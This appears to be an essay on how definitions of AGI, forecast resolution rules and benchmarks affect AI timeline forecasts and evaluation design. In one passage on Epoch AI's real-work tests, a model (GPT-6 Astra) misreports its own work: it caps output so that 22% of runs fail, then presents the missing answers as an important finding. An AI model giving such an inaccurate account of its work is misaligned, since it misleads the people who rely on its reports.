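### Metaculus's two questions

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have to work from much more specific rules. A user called Anthony (2020) posted the weaker of its two main AGI questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It requires a single system to pass four tests:

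- It has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, of the kind used for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
- It has to do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It has to match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It has to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

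The stronger question drops "weakly" from the title. Its rules, as reproduced in a market on the prediction site Manifold, include a two-hour Turing test with images and audio as well as text, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine. The system also has to control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, and show competence across many fields.

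Neither rule covers jobs, costs or economic growth. Software that did all the world's office work would fail the stronger rule if it couldn't build the model car. A judge might also identify a machine by some harmless quirk long after the machine had transformed the economy.

| Median forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
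| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

Both questions were still open at the later date. Most of the change in the stronger forecast came after February 2026, when a copy saved by Longterm Wiki still showed April 2033. The weaker forecast moved by only six weeks in a year of rapid progress, perhaps because it now depends less on what AI can do than on whether anyone will run the tests as the rule requires. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted every condition as met except the Atari game. But he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT, while the rule requires one system to meet every condition. It would also be hard to show that a model trained on much of the web had seen fewer than ten SAT exams.

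Readers often mistake a forecast's headline for the criteria that resolve it. In July 2023, when the weaker forecast stood at January 2026, The Decoder described it as a prediction of "weak human-like AI." The article's headline, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), preserved in a repost by the Lifeboat Foundation, left out "weak." Passing the four tests would not make an AI human-like, and the question was still unresolved when January 2026 passed.

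The stronger question may have the same problem. In a Manifold market titled *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, people bet on whether the market's creator will be unwilling to call the system that meets the question's criteria AGI. The market probability was 76%, although very few people had traded.

### A panel that decides whether AGI exists

The resolution rule can rely on future experts instead of a list of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's standing panel in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

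AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system still qualifies if running it costs up to five times as much as human labor. A footnote in the same article instead describes AGI as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work.

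The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. People can easily omit that condition when they quote these dates. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

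This AGI is easier to achieve than the AI Impacts survey's HLMI in most respects. It excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of tasks and can cost more than people. Yet the institute's experts gave it a later date than AI researchers gave HLMI in 2023, even though the experts answered after more than two further years of fast progress. The definitions can't explain the later date. The two surveys asked different people in different ways, and either difference could have affected the dates more than the definitions did.

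The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies. Experts gave an average 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher, but they gave only about a 20% chance (0.8 × 25%) of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first number is an average and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that many of these experts think AI could transform the world without first meeting the institute's definition of AGI. Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects because of this possibility.

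Relying on a future panel avoids tests that become outdated, but readers can mistake a forecast of the panel's vote shares for the probability of each outcome. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, and reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the error. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" answers 30%, even if they see no chance that most of the panel will. The institute corrected the report, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the chance of a majority.

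### What different methods forecast

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI, including doing most economically valuable work, matching an educated adult's mental abilities, pursuing goals independently and automating AI research. They also distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could therefore both be right.

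Different forecasting methods tend to predict different events. Respondents to most expert surveys estimate when a capability will be feasible, Metaculus forecasters predict when a system will pass particular tests, and the biological anchors method estimates when developers can afford to train transformative AI. Comparing their dates as if they referred to the same event mixes differences in method with differences in what is being predicted.

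Sarma and colleagues think forecasting platforms probably give earlier dates partly because a checkable rule has to be narrow, and narrow targets are easier to meet. This is true of Metaculus's weaker question but not of every precise rule. Each added condition makes a target harder to meet, even one like the model car requirement, which has little to do with most people's idea of AGI.

Shared abbreviations cause further confusion. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also asked about "HLMI," but used it to mean human-level machine intelligence, which required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks and had no condition about cost. The RAND review, which is about the importance of definitions, makes two errors about those in the AI Impacts survey. Its methods chapter attributes to that survey an older survey's definition,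 which only requires machines to do most professions as well as a typical person. The chapter also states that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, which the AI Impacts survey had told respondents to disregard. Language models drafted most of the review, but researchers checked it.

The review concludes that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. These are seven famous mathematical problems, so the experts almost certainly had the same event in mind but disagreed about how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

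Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected such a solution in about 27 years, or around 2050. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude settled one of the seven in November 2026, three years after the survey. No reasonable change in the definition would remove an error that large, though a skeptic could still ask how much Alpöge could contribute before the solution no longer counts as AI's.

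### One forecaster, several events

When one person or group dates several events, differences between people can't explain the gaps between the dates. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project each publish their own dates for events they define in the same way. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI," or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

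In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Lifland had previously put TED-AI at the start of 2035, and the update moved their TED-AI dates about a year and a half earlier, which implies mid-2033 for Lifland. His date for TED-AI, the harder event, is therefore about three years later than his date for an Automated Coder, which is itself two years later than Kokotajlo's. Disagreement about the world affects the date nearly as much as the definition does here, even between colleagues who use the same forecasting model.

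| Forecaster | Easier or earlier event | Harder or later event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Automated Coder, mid-2030 | TED-AI, about mid-2033 | 3 years |
| Metaculus | Weaker question, 2027 | Stronger question, 2030 | 3 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 8-hour software tasks, 2028 | AGI, 2047 if this century | 19 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 8-hour software tasks, 2030 | AGI, 2050 if this century | 20 years |

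The software event in the last two rows, an 80% success rate on METR's eight-hour tasks, may already have happened. In METR's November update, the best models had a 50% horizon of about a work week, and 80% horizons have usually been about a fifth as long, which would be about eight hours. The experts' forecasts were probably several years too late, even though the event was precisely defined.

The gaps in the table also show that there is no standard way to convert a date for one event into a date for another. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected an Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did, but TED-AI later. The two can agree on the definitions and still disagree about how much harder it is to automate everything else than to automate programming. A theory of intelligence might help with that question, but a better definition of AGI would not.

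Researchers sometimes compare forecasters by applying one definition to all of their forecasts. FutureSearch does this for several well-known forecasters, using the automation of most purely cognitive labor as the definition, but concedes that it is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. It is safer to fix the wording before anyone answers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave five groups the same written scenarios of AI progress and asked for economic forecasts. Differences between the groups' forecasts are then less likely to come from different understandings of AGI.

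### The drive to the Bay Area

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares forecasting AGI to driving to the Bay Area, where a vague destination matters more as the driver gets closer. Someone setting out from New York, about 2,900 miles away, doesn't need to know whether the trip ends in San Francisco or San Jose, which are about 50 miles apart. The driver has to choose on reaching Sacramento, about 90 miles from San Francisco.

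Metaculus's forecasts allow a rough test. In 2020, the forecast was about 2051 for the weaker question and about 2070 for the stronger one. That 19-year gap was around 60% of the 31 years left until the earlier date. By the second half of 2026, the gap had shrunk to about three years, but the earlier date was only about a year away, so the gap was about three times the time left. As Irving's comparison suggests, the choice of definition has become more important relative to the time left, though it now changes the date by fewer years.

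The comparison is less convincing for forecasts made from far away, where the difference between destinations should look small. A 60% gap between forecasts is much larger, relative to the whole trip, than the distance between San Francisco and San Jose. The AI Impacts survey also doesn't fit the comparison. Its two definitions described practically the same milestone, but respondents still put one 69 years later than the other. They lacked a reliable estimate of how far away the milestone was, and a more precise definition would not have given them one.

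*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* uses a similar comparison, a holiday in New York, to argue that AGI must be close because people now argue over whether it has arrived. The disagreement is some evidence, since hardly anyone thought that the chess programs of the 1990s might be AGI. But it suggests only that AGI is near under the easier definitions. People could argue about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, as they did in September 2026, while the automation of every occupation was still decades away. Companies also have commercial reasons to start the argument early.

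A forecaster who would give between 75% and 90% for AGI by 2100 under every reasonable definition can answer "about 80%" without choosing one. A commenter on *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* therefore goes too far in objecting that AGI is too poorly specified for any probability to be valid, but the objection is much stronger for nearer dates. Metaculus's forecasters give about a 50% chance of AGI by November 2030 on their stronger question, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give their version of AGI less than 20%. Some of that difference comes from asking different people, but anyone who quotes a probability of "AGI by 2030" without saying how AGI was defined has left out information that could more than double the figure.

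## Whether test scores predict real work

Forecasters who agree on an event and its wording still need a bridging assumption, and many base it on test scores. Psychologists call how well a score predicts a later or different outcome its predictive validity. A company that hires by examination can check this by comparing new employees' marks with their performance a year later. For AI, a score might correctly predict which of two models will be more useful in a job without showing whether either can do the job. Supporters of a theory of intelligence expect scores to mislead people about unfamiliar work, but a useful theory would also identify the kinds of work for which scores are misleading.

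### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI can compare models' scores on its capabilities index, the ECI, with their performance on work its staff know well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the index.

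Epoch had published a similar test in October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch marked the results against a rubric listing what it would expect from a person's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions on every task.

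Some of the failures were errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis.

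A model that scores 65% may rarely complete a whole task, so the score doesn't mean that Epoch could hand over 65% of its work. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model has the same chance of meeting each one, independently. It would meet all ten about 1% of the time if that chance were 65%, and 60% of the time if it were 95%. Real rubric items aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues point out that models may be earning their points on the easier items. Still, a model could plausibly go from almost never finishing a task to usually finishing it while its rubric score rises by only 30 points.

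One task, making a basic chart, has already crossed that threshold. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated this step and removed it from the test. Because Epoch leaves out work that AI can do, the average score can't measure how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over.

The results give the ECI limited support as a way to rank models. In October, Astra tied for first place both on the index and at Epoch's work. Fable 5.1 did equally well at the work but was slightly behind on the index, tied with Gemini 4 Argon at 166. But nobody could have predicted from an index score that the leading models would still fall short of an employee. A forecaster who wants to know when AI can replace Epoch's researchers has to calibrate the index against their work, and 11 tasks from one research organization are a small sample even for that.

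### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI can observe real work on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
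|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures can be roughly converted into time horizons like METR's. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are taken as the middle of the two ranges, a logistic curve through the October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours. In METR's November tests, the best models had a horizon of about a work week, nearly 20 times as long. The gap seems to be even larger at higher reliability, since the figures Naam gives imply that OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

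The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so the horizon would have doubled about every five months. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months. Each of these curves is based on only two estimated figures, and the March result is well outside the ranges that OpenAI reported. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, performance on OpenAI's own work seems to be improving quickly, though from a much lower level than the benchmarks suggest.

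Task length explains only part of the variation. OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users, though both are technical jobs at the same company. An index like the ECI can't predict such a difference until someone has observed AI doing both kinds of work. This favors forecasting from tasks, if forecasters measure the tasks they care about and don't assume that all four-hour tasks are alike.

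### Work that software can't grade

A computer can check whether a program runs faster, but someone has to judge whether a research question is worth asking. A November 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that depend on such judgment. In one, AI models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

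On the first task, Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR's rating of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar," compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The ratings show considerable progress, although the count of useful designs suggests complete failure. Both can be accurate if a design could pass METR's bar without being good enough to use. For a forecaster, the improvement over the year matters at least as much as the count.

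METR's reports on individual models show a similar contrast. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether the newer model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

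Two tests that METR (2026) used for Opus 5.5 in September illustrate the difference in grading. One was a version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which is graded by training time. The other was a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, where people may reasonably disagree about the right rating. Developers can use reinforcement learning much more easily on the contest than on the arguments.

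This difference supports Erdil's explanation of which tasks AI masters first, since he expected faster progress where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but notes that the three measures showing the acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics, so it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Unlike a general score, a modest theory like Erdil's gives forecasters a reason to expect weaker results on a particular kind of work that hasn't been tested.

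The explanation also doesn't imply that AI systems can never learn judgment. METR's ratings rose within a year, and nobody knows whether training on checkable problems will eventually be enough. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks requiring judgment will remain hard to establish. Forecasters who extrapolate from task results therefore have the least evidence about the part of AI research where they most need a trend.

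### Two samples of paid work

Two benchmarks released in the autumn of 2025 use tasks from paid work to avoid artificial problems. For GDPval, OpenAI started with nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. It then selected 44 occupations from those sectors that have high total wages and consist mainly of desk work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

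The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of paid projects that freelancers had already completed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications among the types of work. Human evaluators compare the AI's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept it as at least equally good.

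| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 fields |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Measure | share of comparisons in which the AI's work was as good or better | share of projects in which the AI's work was as good or better |
| Best result at release | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

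GPT-5 therefore looked close to professional standard on one benchmark and almost useless on the other. A forum reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues contrasted the 1.7% with the model's AGI Score of 57%. The comparison shows why *A Definition of AGI* warned against using the AGI Score to predict automation.

Differences between the benchmarks could explain such a gap. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and the instructions contain what the AI needs. The freelance projects take about four times as long on average and often end in a video, sound file or 3D model. The AI has to work with specialized files and check the result by looking or listening. According to the same reader, 45.6% of failures on the Remote Labor Index involved work below professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

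The mix of work alone could also produce a large difference in scores. A model that succeeds at 60% of document tasks and 5% of multimedia projects would average 54.5% on a sample that is 90% document tasks and 10% multimedia projects, but 10.5% if those shares were reversed. Neither average would measure how much of the economy AI can automate. GDPval leaves out most physical work, and freelance marketplaces leave out most of what permanent employees do.

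Scores on both benchmarks have risen. OpenAI reported 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 the following March. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety also gave these newer models better supporting software, which accounts for some of the improvement. Still, generally stronger models have also become better at freelance work, as one would expect if a common factor underlies both. But a forecaster in 2025 could not have used that factor alone to predict whether the next year's score would be 5% or 50%.

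Scores also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue against choosing tasks by their share of GDP, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from fields where very capable AI earns a high return. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark, which covers chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and eight other fields, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Their selection makes sense for predicting where AI companies will earn money first, if they are right about the revenue, but it would be a poor basis for predicting total employment.

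Price is not a dependable guide to difficulty either. A METR researcher's note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026) describes SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI study of freelance software jobs in which a job's price was not correlated with a model's success rate. The researcher expected price to reflect an engineer's hours and did not know why there was no correlation. A forecast that AI would automate cheap jobs first would have been wrong for that sample.

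These results make it harder to treat "economically valuable work" as a single category. They don't undermine sampling, because a sample supports conclusions only about the kind of work sampled.

### Developers with and without AI

AI can be useful without completing tasks alone. For most of its history, people have used it as an assistant, and an assistant that does good work on half its tasks may save time or waste it. METR tested this in a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools.

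The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it. The models they mainly used, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, were among the best at programming benchmarks at the time. Good scores therefore failed to predict even the direction of the effect for these developers, who knew their projects well and had high standards for the code. The developers also got the direction wrong, which is a reason to distrust surveys about how much time AI saves.

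The result applied to the tools of early 2025 and didn't last. For a follow-up with newer models, METR brought back some of the original developers and recruited others. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up, and by more than the raw data suggest.

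METR also considers the trial method unreliable now, because developers have become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks where they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would then cut the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, AI cuts the total for the remaining seven from 14 hours to 13, a saving of 7%. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task is no longer a good measure of their productivity.

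METR has since tried a design that avoids some of these problems, because participants couldn't withhold the task and none had to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, which METR assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

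The pilot measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not the total benefit of AI. It also used one task with an easily measured goal, the kind of work at which AI has improved most. But such trials are valuable for forecasting from tasks and effects because they measure an effect directly. Predicting the 1.8-fold speedup from a time horizon or an ECI score would require a further assumption about how people and models work together.

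### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how a widely used benchmark can lose its predictive validity. Its 500 problems come from open-source software projects, and human reviewers checked them before OpenAI released the set in 2024. A model receives a description of a bug or a requested feature and has to change the code so that it passes automated tests taken from the project's original fix.

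Both the problems and their solutions were already public, so developers could accidentally include them in training data. This contamination can raise a model's score without making it any better at new problems. When OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark in February 2026, it reported that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

OpenAI also found faulty grading. It audited 138 problems that models often failed and concluded that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests, for instance, required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that scores above about 84% must have passed some of the problems with faulty tests. Remembering the original fix gives a model an advantage on those problems, so a higher score may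 partly reflect better memory.

Tests can also be too lenient. METR asked maintainers of some of the projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests, and found in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. A change can fix the bug but break other code or ignore the project's standards. The models in that study dated from 2024 and 2025, so the proportion may have fallen since. But a company that treated a 70% score as the share of problems it could hand over to AI would have greatly overestimated that share.

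These errors affect the three positions differently. Forecasters who rely on tasks can replace contaminated problems and have people grade a sample of the results, at some expense. A few faulty benchmarks do limited damage to a statistical index, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove an error that most of the benchmarks share, such as including too much work that software can grade. The contamination gives some support to Chollet's argument that practice can produce high scores without general ability. The faulty tests have nothing to do with intelligence, so a better theory of it would not have found them.

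### ARC scores and user preference

Dhar and colleagues argue that tests of intelligence don't predict usefulness any better than these measures of skill. They compare models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle tests based on Chollet's theory, with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ARC and LMArena rankings differ, so users don't necessarily prefer a model with a higher ARC score. A second chart shows that models that do well on ARC don't consistently do well at answering elementary science questions, extracting names and other details from text, or solving programming problems.

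The comparison covers too few models to establish much. Dhar and colleagues describe the correlation as "limited" based on charts, without reporting a coefficient with a confidence interval. With six models, for example, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.9. With 50 models, the range would be about 0.3 to 0.7. Comparing only leading models also weakens the correlation, much as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than in the general population.

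User votes are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. People may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well formatted, and most can't tell whether a long legal or medical answer is correct. A model that is better at solving unfamiliar puzzles might be more useful to a research laboratory and still lose votes for its tone. The charts are therefore evidence against using ARC to predict which chatbot people will like, but only weak evidence against using it to predict which model could do new kinds of work.

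Dhar and colleagues use the comparison to support their proposal to measure performance across a broad range of tasks, but that proposal needs the same kind of evidence. Researchers could take 50 models, record their ARC scores, ECI scores and averages on a broad set of tasks, and see which measure best predicts the models' results on the Remote Labor Index. If ARC scores improved the prediction after accounting for the other two measures, Chollet's theory would have helped to predict performance on work that wasn't designed to test it.

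## Choosing evaluations for a forecast or a decision

A benchmark that predicts performance in one job may be useless for another, so it makes sense to decide what a result is for before choosing a test. Suppose an insurance company has to decide how many of the claims staff who retire next year it should replace. It could choose an evaluation in eight steps:

1. Name the decision. The insurer needs to know how much claims work AI could take over within a year, whether or not anyone considers the AI generally intelligent.
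2. Write down the event and its resolution rule. The event might be that AI takes over 30% of claims work by the end of 2027. The rule might be that staff hours per claim, according to the company's time sheets, must fall by 30%.
3. Define the population of tasks. This is everything the company pays claims staff to do, including phone calls and corrections that no job description mentions.
4. Sample from that population at random, ideally from work logs. Managers who pick tasks by hand tend to pick tidy ones.
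5. Set a human baseline and a reliability level. The baseline should come from the company's own staff working under normal conditions.
6. State the bridging assumption. Here it is that success on the sampled tasks will turn into fewer staff hours, after allowing for checking, software costs and customers who insist on talking to a person.
7. Check predictive validity on past models. The insurer can run last year's models on the same sample and see whether their scores would have predicted how much work they actually took over.
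8. Plan for saturation. The insurer should keep some harder tasks in reserve and decide what will replace the test once models pass nearly all of it.

People often announce a goal before they write its resolution rule. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. They could then choose a definition to fit whatever OpenAI had built. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition of AGI, who gains from a particular verdict, and who can certify or revise it. The same questions apply to the insurer, so if the head of claims earns a bonus for automation, someone else should check the time sheets.

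The reliability level determines how much testing the insurer has to do. A model with a true success rate of 95% has less than a 5% chance of completing 59 independent tasks in a row, since 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048. Completing all 59 is therefore good evidence that the rate is higher than 95%. Equally good evidence that the rate is higher than 99% would require 299 successes in a row.

### Two models with the same average

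Changing either the weighting or the reliability level can reverse a ranking. The invented numbers below show how often two models succeed at five kinds of insurance work.

| Work | Share of staff hours | Share of wages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims | 25% | 10% | 60% | 98% |
| Answering customers | 25% | 15% | 65% | 97% |
| Checking documents | 20% | 20% | 70% | 96% |
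| Assessing damage | 15% | 25% | 75% | 35% |
| Pricing policies | 15% | 30% | 80% | 24% |

If all five kinds of work count equally, both models average 70%. Other ways of summarizing the same results favor one model or the other.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 70% | 70% |
| Average, weighted by hours | 68.5% | 76.8% |
| Average, weighted by wages | 72.5% | 59.5% |
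| Share of wages for work done with at least 50% reliability | 100% | 45% |
| Share of wages for work done with at least 95% reliability | 0% | 45% |

Hours are the better weight for predicting how many people the insurer will need, and wages are better for predicting how much money it could save. The right reliability level depends on how long checking takes. Suppose an employee can check each result in a fifth of the time the task normally takes, and redoes every failure from scratch. Model A would then save 72.5 − 20 = 52.5% of the wage bill, before paying for the AI. If checking takes half the normal time, A saves only 22.5%. Model B could do its three reliable kinds of work unchecked and save 45%, if the company can tolerate errors in 2 to 4% of cases.

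### A ten-year labor forecast

A state government deciding how many retraining places to fund for office workers has a problem like the insurer's, but harder and over a longer period. It might forecast whether paid hours in office occupations will be 30% lower in 2036 than in 2026. A recession could also cause this fall, so the resolution rule should compare these occupations with others that AI affects less.

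The state might weight jobs by pay, as in a proposal by Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann that *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes. An AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" if it does a job well enough to be hired by an employer who doesn't know that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass the test for half of all "money-weighted" jobs. One job that pays $200,000 then counts as much as five that pay $40,000. These weights would suit a forecast of income tax receipts, but someone planning retraining should count each worker equally.

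GDPval's office tasks could serve as a first sample, but they come with most of the necessary context, so the state would want to add tasks from employers' own records. Even a perfect sample would become less representative over ten years. If 3% of the hours spent on the old kinds of work shift to new kinds each year, only about 74% of hours in 2036 will go to the kinds of work in the sample (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74).

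The state could check predictive validity by running 2023 models on the sample and seeing whether the occupations in which they did best had lost the most hours by 2026. A good result would be encouraging, but it would cover three years in which people mostly used AI as an assistant. Adoption and new work probably add more uncertainty to a ten-year forecast than the test scores do, so the state might learn more from surveying employers annually than from enlarging its sample. It should also track wages, since they could fall for years before hours do.

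### Safety thresholds for automated AI research

AI developers set capability thresholds to decide when they need stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI crosses the threshold for automated research if Anthropic's models can "fully substitute" for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation is plausibly a major reason that aggregate AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast.

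The condition about staff is task-based, but Anthropic can't observe full substitution without trying it and has to infer it from smaller tests. The condition about progress is statistical and easy to misread. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years of that progress into one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

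In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it did not mean doubling the productivity of researchers. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and computing power grew as before, the yearly gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, only one and a half times the normal rate. Algorithms would have to advance at three times their normal pace to reach 81, which is twice the normal rate.

Anthropic also needs a scale for aggregate capabilities, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress, depending on where the analyst places the break in the trend. That choice alone could therefore decide whether the rate of progress appears to have doubled. Lewis's objection that such indexes aren't interval scales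 is especially damaging here, because it means that even an exact ratio can't show that the rate has doubled.

Many of the task-based tests have become too easy for current models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Daily users know things about a model that a benchmark can't capture, but these employees were judging their own company's product, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI saved them time. Anthropic acknowledged in February that ruling out its earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

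By August, models had saturated even the best task-based tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The news site SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had concluded that the pace of progress had not yet doubled, but that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

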